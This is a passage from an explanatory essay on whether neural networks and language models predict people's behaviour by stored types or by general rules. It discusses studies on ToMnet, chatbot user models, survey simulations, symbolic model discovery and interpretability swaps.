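A probe for Anna's belief tests for something that could apply to anyone in her position. A model might also record what kind of person she is and predict that she will do what such people typically do. Its prototypes would then be of people, such as the typical pensioner or gambler, rather than of situations.

If a network predicts behaviour from types of people, its predictions should get worse as a person departs from the typical member of their group. When it simulates many members of one group, the simulated members should differ from one another less than real members do. And if researchers shift its activations along the direction that represents a type, its predictions about many of the person's actions should change together.

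### ToMnet and its kinds of agent

An early network made such types visible, although the "people" were programs moving around a grid. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built ToMnet, which watches an agent and predicts what it will do next. ToMnet has three parts:

1. The character net turns each of the agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists up. The total, called the character embedding, stands for what this agent is like.
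2. The mental state net combines the character embedding with what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
3. The prediction net takes both results and the current grid, and gives a probability for each possible next move.

In one experiment, the agents were themselves small trained networks of three species: some were blind, some saw a five-by-five window of squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. Each agent also preferred one of four coloured objects. ToMnet trained on 120 agents and was then tested on 120 new ones.

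At first Rabinowitz and colleagues found hardly any structure in the character embeddings. They then added a penalty on the amount of information an embedding could carry, and clear clusters appeared. Two of each embedding's eight numbers separated the species, and two more separated the preferred objects. ToMnet also split the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, those that went round the walls clockwise and those that went anticlockwise.

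As with the hidden unit *H*, we can't tell from clusters alone whether the network uses prototypes. These clusters look like a store of types, but the researchers had designed the agents as distinct kinds, and the clusters only became visible when the network had to compress.

A simpler experiment shows why a loss of accuracy on unusual agents doesn't tell us either. Here each agent had fixed probabilities for its five actions (four moves and staying put), and the species differed in how strongly their members favoured one action. If an agent has gone left *n* times in *N* observations, the best estimate of the chance that it goes left next is

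(*n* + α) / (*N* + 5α)

where α is small for a species whose members nearly always repeat themselves and large for one whose members wander. After a single move to the left, this gives 96% when α is 0.01 and 25% when α is 3. ToMnet learned to approximate these estimates. A ToMnet trained on the repetitive species therefore does badly on a wanderer. Yet the formula is a general one that treats every agent alike, and it goes wrong only because of what it assumes about the population. Poor predictions for atypical people are what we would expect from prototypes, but also from a rule combined with the wrong expectations.

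Rabinowitz and colleagues also gave ToMnet a version of the false-belief task. An agent saw its favourite object, then had to walk to a star before coming back for it. When it reached the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent noticed only swaps within two squares, while ToMnet saw the whole grid. ToMnet correctly predicted that agents would head back to the old place after a swap they couldn't see. The results were much the same when its training had included no swaps, so it can't have relied on remembering agents that a swap had deceived. It may just have learned that distant parts of the grid have little effect on an agent's next step.

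The network's predictions changed less and less as the swaps got further away, even when every agent had the same field of view, so it had not learned a sharp limit to what an agent could see. This gradual fading is more like resemblance than a rule about visibility, though an imprecisely learned rule might look the same. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) reports that ToMnet+, one of the later systems that extended the design, infers an agent's social network from its past movements and predicts where the agent wants to go with over 80% accuracy.

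### What a chatbot records about its user

A language model has no separate part that represents character, so researchers have to look for representations of it in the model's activations. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, a small chatbot model from Meta that is now several generations old. They had two language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, then trained probes to predict these attributes from the chatbot's activations.

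They then steered the chatbot as it answered 30 questions for each attribute. The answers might depend on the attribute, as with how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, with its activations pushed in opposite directions. GPT-4 had to match each answer to the type of user it was meant for, so guessing would succeed half the time.

| Attribute | Categories | Best probe accuracy | Steering success |
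| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 4 | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 2 | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 3 | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 97% | 97% |

The probes that read the attributes most accurately were trained on activations from just after the chatbot was asked to identify the attribute. But directions taken from the end of the user's own message, where the chatbot was about to answer an ordinary request, steered its answers more reliably.

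So a single direction affects the answers to many different questions, as the type account predicts. By Davies's standard, it is also a candidate for a causal common factor. But the chatbot was asked to advise the user rather than to predict what the user would do. The conversations are another weakness, because a language model playing a poor user may write a caricature. A probe trained on caricatures could find the model's stereotype of poor people without showing that the model applies it to real ones.

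When Chen and colleagues asked the chatbot about travel to Hawaii, it first offered direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A model that reasoned from the user's lack of money might recommend the cheaper connecting flight, but would have no reason to deny that direct flights exist. The answer seems more likely to come from an association between poor people and connecting flights, although one example is weak evidence.

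A better test would check whether changing the attribute also changes predictions about things it shouldn't affect. If the model has a prototype of a poor person, shifting its representation of a user towards "poor" should also change its predictions about other traits it associates with poor people, such as taste in music. If the model instead records low income as a single fact and reasons from it, the shift should mostly affect its predictions about decisions involving money.

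### Groups with too little variety

The evidence on variety comes mainly from researchers worried about companies replacing survey respondents with language models. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people. They covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability, and asked open questions about topics such as immigration and what it is like to be a woman in America. For each identity, they collected 100 answers from people who had it and 100 from each model, which they told to speak from that perspective.

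All four models gave less varied answers than the people did on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three. Making GPT-4's word choice more random didn't solve this, because its answers turned into gibberish before they became as varied as people's.

Wang and colleagues also asked people to answer as members of groups they didn't belong to. When the models answered the question about life in America as a white person, their answers were closer to these imitations than to white people's own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). For people with impaired vision, the same was true in 18 of 24. The researchers argue that this is because text naming a group is often written by outsiders. The models may well have learned how outsiders see the typical member.

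Their explanation of the flattening is less convincing. They argue that training rewards a model for producing the likeliest text, which discourages variety. But suppose 60% of a group say yes to some question and 40% say no. A model that gives "yes" a probability of *q* has an average training loss of

−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*)

This is 0.67 when *q* is 0.6 and 1.85 when *q* is 0.99, so training on the group's real answers would penalise flattening. Flattening must therefore have another cause, perhaps the later training that turns a language model into a polite assistant. That training could make a model's answers alike regardless of what it had stored about people.

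More recent models are not all flat in the same way. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models fill in two American surveys as people with given demographic attributes. They treated each person's 100 answers as a point and calculated

coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest simulated person / distance from real people to the nearest other real person

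using the 95th percentile of each distance, so that the score depends on the people who are hardest to match. A score of 1 means that the simulated people do as well as a second sample of real ones. On the World Values Survey the models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing every answer at random from the real answers of the group, with no regard for which answers go together, scored 1.16.

Kumagae and Kaneko then measured the distances in the other direction, from simulated people to real ones. Three models, including Llama-3.3-70B, stayed unusually close to some real people and missed the rest, as they would if they stored typical members. On the election survey, the other three gave combinations of answers unlike any real person's. They also covered the real people poorly, but the problem was not too little variety. Stronger models, and prompts that included all of a simulated person's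 earlier answers, brought some scores close to or below that of the random draws.

Varied predictions for a group wouldn't rule out stored types, as long as each type allowed for a range of answers. One of the comparison methods was a statistical model that assumes each demographic group contains two types of person and gives each type its own probability for every answer. It scored 1.11 on the World Values Survey, better than all six language models in the main test, though it had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the same people whose answers it had to match.

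Correctly predicting differences between groups is not evidence against types either, because a network that stores a typical member of each group should be best at this task. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports predicting the direction of such differences correctly 84.3% of the time without interviewing anyone.

### Interviews and demographic labels

If a model relies on types because it knows nothing else about a person, more information should improve its predictions. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, about topics from their childhoods to their views on policing. They put each transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. Other prompts replaced the transcript with either the person's age,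 gender, race and political ideology or a short self-description.

The people and their simulations then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The people answered again two weeks later and gave the same answers 81% of the time. The simulations built from interviews matched the people's answers 69% of the time, or 85% as often as the people matched their own. That ratio was 71% for the simulations built from demographics and 70% for those built from self-descriptions.

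Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit from extra information in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used people's answers to more than 500 questions to build "digital twins" of them, then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748. Accuracy was 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 with no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

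A model can score well for accuracy on this scale by staying near the middle, so a better measure is whether people who score higher than others on an outcome have twins who do too. The average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20 for the full twins, 0.15 for the demographic twins and 0.08 for twins with no information. The extra answers helped the model tell people apart, but only a little.

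In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated their study with a far more capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, and checked for several of the distortions that Peng and colleagues had found. Some versions now received both the interview and the person's other survey answers.

| | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
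| Correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Agreement with the person | 61% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreement with a simulation of nobody in particular | 75% | 64% | |

With only demographic facts, the model's answers for a person were closer to its answers for nobody in particular than to the person's own. With the interview and survey, this reversed. The simulated people also became more varied and less predictable from their politics, though they still fell short of real people on both. The older GPT-4o had shown little loss of variety even with demographic facts alone, so flattening isn't an inevitable result of giving a model a label. (Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops simulations of this kind.)

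The extra information did not improve predictions in economic games, in which people decided how to share money or whether to trust a stranger. The simulations' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the information provided, and predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. This may explain part of the disagreement between the two teams. Information about someone's attitudes helps a model predict their other attitudes, but the questions in the studies by Peng and colleagues were often about new situations.

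Park and colleagues also found that an interview contains the answer to about one survey question in ten and gives a basis for inferring the answers to about four more in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model presumably has to rely on how similar people usually answer.

### Stereotyped premises

These results are hard to interpret because rules and prototypes can lead to the same prediction. For the student without a supervisor, the model may apply two rules, that a full-time student is unlikely to have a job and that somebody without a job has no supervisor. Or it may compare this person with a typical student, who has no supervisor either.

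The same goes for stereotyped output in general. A model that is told only that somebody is a pensioner has to get the pensioner's beliefs and desires from somewhere. If it assumes the typical ones and then applies a general principle to them, its predictions will be stereotyped and will hardly vary, even though the principle covers everyone. In symbols,

P(action | group) = sum of P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire | group)

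where the sum runs over all the combinations of belief and desire. The second factor can be a crude stereotype while the first is a perfectly general rule.

One of GPT-4's answers in the study by Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. Speaking about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. That is an absurd thing for a blind person to dwell on, but the model seems to have inferred the remark from the person's impaired vision rather than recalled what blind people typically say about immigration.

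The economic games also give some support to this view. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, simulated players made choices closer to the one that earns the most money than real players did, and more information about the person didn't change this. A model that stored typical players should reproduce their typical generosity, while one that applied the principle "people choose what pays them most" too widely would make this mistake. The model may also have learned the textbook solutions to these games, so the evidence is weak.

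### Stating the beliefs and desires outright

To separate the two explanations, researchers could take away the model's need to guess. Suppose Mia, a student of 20, and Walter, a pensioner of 74, each want to cross town as quickly as possible, by bus or by rented scooter. One model uses the rule that people take whichever they believe is faster, and assumes that 73% of students and 27% of pensioners believe it is the scooter. Another compares people with a typical scooter rider, who is young and thinks the scooter is faster, and a typical bus passenger, who is old and thinks the bus is. With the similarity formula used for the umbrellas, and *c* again at 1, they give these chances of taking the scooter:

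| What we tell the model | Rule with stereotyped premises | Prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student | 73% | 73% |
| Pensioner | 27% | 27% |
| Student who thinks the scooter is faster | 100% | 88% |
| Pensioner who thinks the scooter is faster | 100% | 50% |
| Student who thinks the bus is faster | 0% | 50% |
| Pensioner who thinks the bus is faster | 0% | 12% |

We can't tell the two models apart when we give them only the label. Once we also state the belief, the label no longer affects the first model's predictions, but it still shifts the second model's by 38 percentage points.

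A real experiment would need many such pairs, and would have to control for other differences that a label might imply. Walter might have a bad knee or a free bus pass, and a model could reasonably take this into account even if the story didn't mention it. The stories should say that both people can ride and that the price is the same. Better still, they should use choices that age doesn't obviously affect. Researchers should also test some real students and pensioners in the same situation. If pensioners who think the scooter is faster still avoid it, a model that predicts this is right.

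A model could also do well by repeating whichever vehicle is described as faster. To prevent this, some characters should want to arrive as late as possible, perhaps because they are avoiding a relative, so that the right answer depends on both belief and desire. Even then, if the label makes no difference, that would show only that the model's predictions don't depend on types of people. The model might still compare people by their beliefs and desires alone.

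Steering would make the test harder to pass by accident. Researchers could find the direction for age, as Chen and colleagues did, and push the model's activations for Walter towards "young", both in stories that state his belief and in stories that don't. If the model uses age only to guess what he believes, the push should change its prediction only when his belief is unstated, and the output of a probe for that belief should change too. If the model compares him with typical riders and passengers, the push should change the prediction in both kinds of story.

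## Replacing the network with one formula or many narrow rules

Probing and steering start from a guess about what a network records, such as Walter's age or his belief about the scooter. Another approach starts from the network's predictions and looks for a formula that predicts people's behaviour equally well. Finding such a formula may suggest that the network learned it, but does not prove it.

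The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a flexible network on people's choices.
2. Search for a formula short enough to read, and fit its few free numbers to the same choices.
3. Use both to predict new choices.
4. Compare the scores. The difference is what the formula misses.

A network trained on enough data serves as a benchmark because it gives a rough idea of how predictable people's choices are. People are inconsistent, so no model predicts them perfectly, and without a benchmark it is hard to tell whether a theory that gets 80% of choices right is close to the limit or far from it.

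### Ten thousand gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) applied this method to choices between two gambles. They collected people's choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They trained each network on about 9,000 pairs and used it to predict people's choices on the rest.

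The most flexible network received every payoff and probability in both gambles and could combine them in any way. The others had to obey constraints taken from theories of choice, each network in this list keeping the constraints on the ones before it:

1. The network values each gamble separately, without looking at the other one.
2. It gets that value by adding up the possible outcomes, each counted as a subjective value for the payoff times a subjective weight for the probability. This is the form of prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979.
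3. It takes probabilities at face value. This gives expected utility theory.
4. It takes payoffs at face value as well, which leaves the plain expected value.

For expected utility, the value of a gamble is

V = *u*(*x*₁) × *p*₁ + *u*(*x*₂) × *p*₂ + …

where *x* is a payoff, *p* its probability and *u* the subjective value of money. A gamble that pays 4 with a probability of 80% has an expected value of 3.2, which beats 3 for certain. But if *u* is the square root, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the certain 3 is worth 1.73, so the formula predicts the safe choice. Peterson and colleagues didn't choose the shape of *u* themselves. They built a small network that turns a payoff into a utility, used the probabilities as the last layer of weights, and let training find the shape.

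| Model | Problems on which it predicted the more popular gamble |
| --- | --- |
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Network without constraints | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |

Predictions improved most when the network took both gambles as input together, so how attractive people find a gamble depends on the other gamble offered. Peterson and colleagues then looked for the problems where the simpler theories predicted choices least well compared with the network. In many of these, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. Others involved a choice between a likely loss and high uncertainty.

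The mixture of theories is their attempt to put this into a readable form. It has two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, and it blends them differently for each problem:

V = sum of [*w* *u*₁(*x*) + (1 − *w*) *u*₂(*x*)] × [*v* π₁(*p*) + (1 − *v*) π₂(*p*)]

After training, *u*₁ treated gains and losses alike, while *u*₂ gave losses more weight. The weighting function π₁ left probabilities unchanged, and π₂ exaggerated small ones. If *u*₂ counts losses double, for example, an even chance of winning or losing 10 is worth 0 when *w* is 1 and 5 − 10 = −5 when *w* is 0. When one gamble is better in every outcome, the model skips this calculation and predicts a fixed chance that people choose the worse one.

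The mixture does 0.66 percentage points worse than the unconstrained network, or about seven problems in a thousand. But it isn't quite a formula, because two further networks take both gambles as input and set *w* and *v*. They seem to rely mainly on the best and worst outcomes, the spread of outcomes and the number of losses. That leaves the original question open for these smaller networks, which could be applying a rule or comparing each problem with typical ones.

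The scores also compare each model with people, not the two models with each other. The unconstrained network is wrong on 15.19% of problems and the mixture on 15.85%. Their predictions could therefore differ on as few as 0.66% of problems, if they are wrong on the same ones, or as many as 31%, if they are wrong on different ones. Peterson and colleagues report that problems the mixture treats alike tend to form clusters in the network's hidden activations. That suggests the two models respond to similar differences between problems, though clusters don't show how the network arrives at its answer. Anyone claiming that a formula replaces the network should check that it reproduces the network's mistakes.

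### Networks small enough to read

A recurrent network carries some of its activations over from one trial to the next, so its predictions can depend on earlier trials. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted very small recurrent networks to the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. In one task, two monkeys chose between two options. One option gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, until the odds reversed without warning.

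Networks needed only two hidden units to best predict the monkeys' choices, and four to best predict those of mice in a harder task. On the animal data, these networks beat each of more than 30 established models with the same number of changing quantities, but they needed 500 to 3,000 choices per animal. People had made only 150 to 200 choices each, so Ji-An and colleagues trained one large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small network for each person to imitate the large one. Small networks with five to 20 units worked best for people, though those with two to four still beat existing models of the same size.

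A network with one unit has a single number in which to summarise the past, and its state comes down to the log odds of the next choice:

*L* = log( chance of option 1 / chance of option 2 )

One can read the network by plotting how much *L* changes after each kind of trial against its value before the trial. Suppose the plot shows that *L* shrinks by 30% whenever option 1 fails to pay. If option 1 keeps failing, an animal that starts at *L* = 2 chooses it with a probability of 88%, then 80%, then 73%, and approaches indifference, as in simple reinforcement learning. An ideal reasoner who knows that the odds can reverse would treat a failure of option 1 like a success of option 2, so *L* would fall past zero. The network fitted to one monkey drifted towards indifference, as in reinforcement learning, but its curves had bends that none of the established models had.

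With two units, the network showed something new. In the usual formula, the value of an option that fails to pay drifts towards zero. In the network, it drifted towards the value of the other option:

new value = old value + α × (value of the other option − old value)

Suppose the options are worth 0.8 and 0.3, α is 0.5, and the animal keeps choosing the first and getting nothing. If each failure moves the first value halfway to zero, it falls to 0.4 and then 0.2, so after two failures the animal prefers the second option. If each failure instead moves it halfway to the second option's value, it falls to 0.55 and then 0.425, and it never drops below 0.3. Ji-An and colleagues added this drift toward the other option's value to the standard reinforcement-learning formula, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the two-unit network.

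This formula is more informative about its network than the mixture of theories is, because the researchers derived it from changes in the activity of the network's two units. A network with a few dozen weights also has little room to store typical sessions. But each trial in this task can go only four ways (either option, rewarded or not), so the network never encounters an unfamiliar combination.

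### Programs written by a language model

Researchers can also have a language model search for a program that predicts choices. The model writes a short program that turns past choices and rewards into a prediction, and a computer fits the program's adjustable numbers to the data and scores it. The model then revises the best programs to improve them. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) did this for three species doing the same kind of reward-learning task in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*. The programs predicted choices better than the best models scientists had written by hand, whether the search began from an existing program or from scratch.

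A simple network without constraints still predicted behaviour significantly better than any of the programs, so the programs failed to capture something in the behaviour. Castro and colleagues also found that the search worked better when the prompt described the data and suggested reinforcement learning. A program may therefore resemble a known psychological theory partly because of the prompt.

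A related system, DataDIVER, covers five datasets from people, rats, flies and monkeys. It scores each program by the typical probability the program gives to the choice the subject made. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports that DataDIVER's best-fitting programs beat handwritten models by an average of 4.1 percentage points on new subjects, and by 5.8 points for people.

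In two-player games, too, a neural network predicted people's choices more accurately than the leading handwritten theories of strategic behaviour. The NOMIS Foundation's *The Computer Science of Human Decisions* describes the study, which covered over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games.

Castro and colleagues fitted their programs to the choices of people and animals, not to a network's predictions. Even a good program is therefore a theory of the subjects, and it gives only indirect evidence about any network that predicts their behaviour. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* comes closer to direct evidence about a network, because its method begins by fitting recurrent networks to behaviour. The method is designed to produce equations with few terms.

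### What a matching formula leaves open

Even if a formula reproduced all of a network's predictions, including the mistakes, this would show only that the network's predictions conform to it, since other formulas could fit just as well. Quine made the same point about grammars.

This happens often in practice. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) had a language model search for programs that reproduce people's wrong answers to puzzles about coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a hidden rule and has to apply it to a new grid. The search found programs for 49% of the wrong answers, typically two different programs for the same answer. For 1.7% of the answers it reproduced, the program also fitted every example the person had seen, so the person may have followed a reasonable rule that wasn't the intended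 one. LeGris and colleagues add that a program doesn't by itself describe how the person arrived at the answer.

Ji-An and colleagues found that a formula can mislead researchers about a network too. They examined a network trained to win as many rewards as possible in a two-step task like the one with spaceships. Earlier researchers had taken certain patterns in such a network's choices as a sign that it planned. When Ji-An and colleagues plotted the changes in *L*, the network looked much more like an ideal reasoner tracking which option was currently better. The match was imperfect, because the same *L* could be followed by different changes, depending on what had happened earlier.

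To show that a network computes a formula, one has to find the formula's intermediate quantities inside it. For the constrained networks of Peterson and colleagues there is nothing to find, because the builders put the quantities there. One set of weights turns every payoff into a utility, which is a causal common factor in Davies's sense. For a network without constraints, researchers could use swaps like those that traced Bob's beer. Here is how they might test whether it computes an expected value for gamble A:

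1. Give the network a problem in which A pays 4 with a probability of 80% and B pays 3 for certain. A is worth 3.2, so the formula predicts A.
2. Take a second problem in which A pays 10 with a probability of 20%, and so is worth 2.
3. Using many other pairs of problems, find the directions in the activations that carry the value of A.
4. Copy the activations along those directions from the second problem into the first. The prediction should change to B, because 2 is less than 3.
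5. Do the same with a gamble that pays 32 with a probability of 10%. It is also worth 3.2, so the prediction should stay the same.

A network is least likely to pass the last step by accident. A 10% chance of 32 is a long shot, unlike an 80% chance of 4, so a network that compared gambles with typical ones would probably change its prediction. Peterson and colleagues' best network would probably fail, since it predicts better than any network that has to value gambles separately. A better test for that network would be to find *w*, the number that decides how heavily losses count, and check whether changing it alters predictions across all the problems with losses.

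### A subtraction done by votes

A network that fails such tests may still use rules rather than prototypes. It may contain a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each cover some inputs and whose outputs add up to the answer.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something like this when they looked at how language models do arithmetic in a single step, without writing out any working. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta. Their running example is 226 − 68, which the model completes like this:

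1. Units in the first layer mark features of each number. One responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers ending in 8, such as 68.
2. Attention heads copy the information about 226, the minus sign and 68 to the last token, the equals sign.
3. From layer 16 onwards, other units respond to features of the pair. A unit in layer 24 responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range.
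4. Other units raise the scores of other sets of answers, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Adding two invented units, of kinds that Nikankin and colleagues describe, shows how this can pick out one number. One raises the scores of three-digit answers that start with 1 and end in 8, and the other raises the scores of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

| Answer | Between 150 and 180 | Starts with 1, ends in 8 | Remainder of 2 | Votes |
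| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 178 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 155 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 108 | no | yes | no | 1 |

Only 158 gets all three votes. In the real model, the votes differ in strength and many more units take part.

For each kind of sum, about 200 units per layer (1.5% of them) were enough to reproduce most of Llama's performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these units with a pattern they could describe. When they switched off all the units of one type, accuracy on the sums that type covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, while accuracy on other sums fell less. When they switched off the units of every type that applied to a given sum, accuracy fell much further.

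The 91% figure is weaker evidence than the damage experiments. A unit counted as a match if a pattern covered at least 60% of the sums that activated the unit most, and with so many ranges, remainders and digit patterns to try, some units will match by luck. These models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, so they can't easily subtract digit by digit as children learn to do. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read digits separately might work differently.

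On Davies's account, Llama has no tacit rule of subtraction, because no single mechanism handles all subtraction problems. It doesn't seem to store typical problems either, since the unit for results between 150 and 180 activates for both 226 − 68 and 170 − 5, which have little else in common. Each unit is close to being a rule, but some units don't activate for problems that fit their pattern. These gaps matter more than the number of units. The problems that the model got wrong had more relevant units than the ones it got right, but those units gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

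### Whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, carried out the kind of swap that the gambling networks need. They asked seven language models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" One can answer in two ways:

- Convert both lengths to the same unit, and compare 1.1 m with 1.2 m.
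- Compare the numbers (110 is about 92 times 1.2), compare the units (a centimetre is a hundredth of a metre), and multiply. The result is 0.92, which is less than 1, so the second length is longer.

The two methods give the same answer to every question, so comparing their answers can't distinguish them. But their intermediate quantities differ, because the first method works out both lengths on a common scale, while the second works out how the numbers compare and how the units compare.

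Sasaki and colleagues trained a procedure to find directions for each pair of quantities, then swapped them. For example, they could combine the comparison of numbers from "5 m or 50 m", which is 1/10, with the comparison of units from "3 m or 7 cm", which is 100. The product is 10, so the model should now answer "110 cm". Swaps based on the second method produced the predicted answer more often than swaps based on common-scale lengths, at every layer reported for the main model and at most layers in the others. The alternatives also did better than chance.

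Yet the models don't carry out the second method exactly, because they fail on close comparisons, which the exact method would get right. Sasaki and colleagues used formulas to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base favoured one answer over the other. This table gives the share of the variation that each formula explained. "Close" means that the lengths differed by a factor of less than about 1.6.

| What the formula uses | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
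| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact ratio of the lengths | 69% | 2% |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 69% | 4% |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

110 cm has the larger number but 1.2 m has the larger unit, and the model cannot accurately weigh these two cues when judging which length is greater. It is nearly always right when the cues agree.

Sasaki and colleagues warn that their methods and findings do not uniquely identify how the models compare quantities. They looked only for mechanisms that add up simple cues, and they studied only answers given immediately. A version of Qwen that reasons in writing often converts the units explicitly, which is the first method.

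### Two explanations that pass the same test

Their warning applies well beyond quantities. Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025 that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network. The small network from the apple example shows how. Its first unit is on for people who want the apple and think it is on the left, and its second unit is on for people who avoid the apple and think it is on the right. The network predicts the left-hand box if the two activations add up to more than 0.5.

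One explanation is that the network stores two cases. A test of this starts with someone who wants the apple and thinks it is on the left, for whom the network's activations are (1, 0). The test replaces the first unit's activation with its value for someone who wants the apple and thinks it is on the right, for whom the activations are (0, 0). This changes the activations to (0, 0), and the network predicts the right-hand box, as expected if the first stored case no longer matches.

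The other explanation is that the network computes one quantity for everybody, the sum of the activations, which represents whether belief and desire together point to the left-hand box. The test for this swaps the sum and keeps the difference between the units fixed. The activations (1, 0) become (0.5, −0.5), which add up to 0, and the network again predicts the right-hand box. A swap in the other direction turns (0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), and the network predicts the left-hand box.

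Both explanations pass all of these swaps, although one describes stored cases and the other a single rule. Both tests also produce activations that no real person's data would, such as (1, 1) in some swaps of the first test and (0.5, −0.5) in the second. Switching off the second unit favours the stored cases, because the network then gets only the avoiders wrong. A defender of the rule could reply that this just damages half of the machinery that computes the sum. A successful swap therefore supports an explanation only against rivals that predict a different result, and researchers should say which rivals they have tested.

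### What votes about people would look like

None of the evidence for bags of heuristics comes from tasks about people. Subtraction and the comparison of lengths have exact answers, which most questions about what someone will do don't have. But it is easy to imagine a language model predicting Anna's action in the same way, with units that respond to these features of the story:

| Feature | Vote for the left-hand box |
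| --- | --- |
| Anna was out of the room when Ben moved the apple | +2 |
| The question says "thinks", not "looks for" | +0.5 |
| The apple is now in the right-hand box | −1 |
| Anna could see what Ben was doing | −1.5 |

If the chance of predicting the left-hand box is 1/(1 + exp(−total)), the usual story with "thinks" has a total of 1.5, which gives 82%. With "looks for", the chance is 73%. If Anna watches through the window from outside, the first and last features both apply, so the total for the "thinks" version is 0 and the chance is 50%. A model that worked out what Anna believes would predict the apple's new location, because she saw the apple move.

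The three accounts predict different mistakes:

| Change | One rule about belief | Prototype | Bag of heuristics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odd but irrelevant details, such as a lighthouse and a violin case | no effect | less certain | no effect, unless some unit responds to them |
| Familiar cues that point in opposite directions | still correct | follows whichever typical story is closer | close to guessing |
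| Damage to one group of units | spoils every prediction that depends on belief | spoils one type of story | slightly weakens many predictions |

Researchers could start with the 192 passages that Trott and colleagues gave to 41 models, because the passages vary four details independently. A model with a single accurate rule should respond only to whether the character saw the move, while a model with many narrow rules should also respond to the wording and the order of the places. But the answers would again show only which rules the model's behaviour conforms to, so researchers would also have to find the units that respond to each detail, switch them off one group at a time, and check whether this changes the answers only for passages in which that detail appears.
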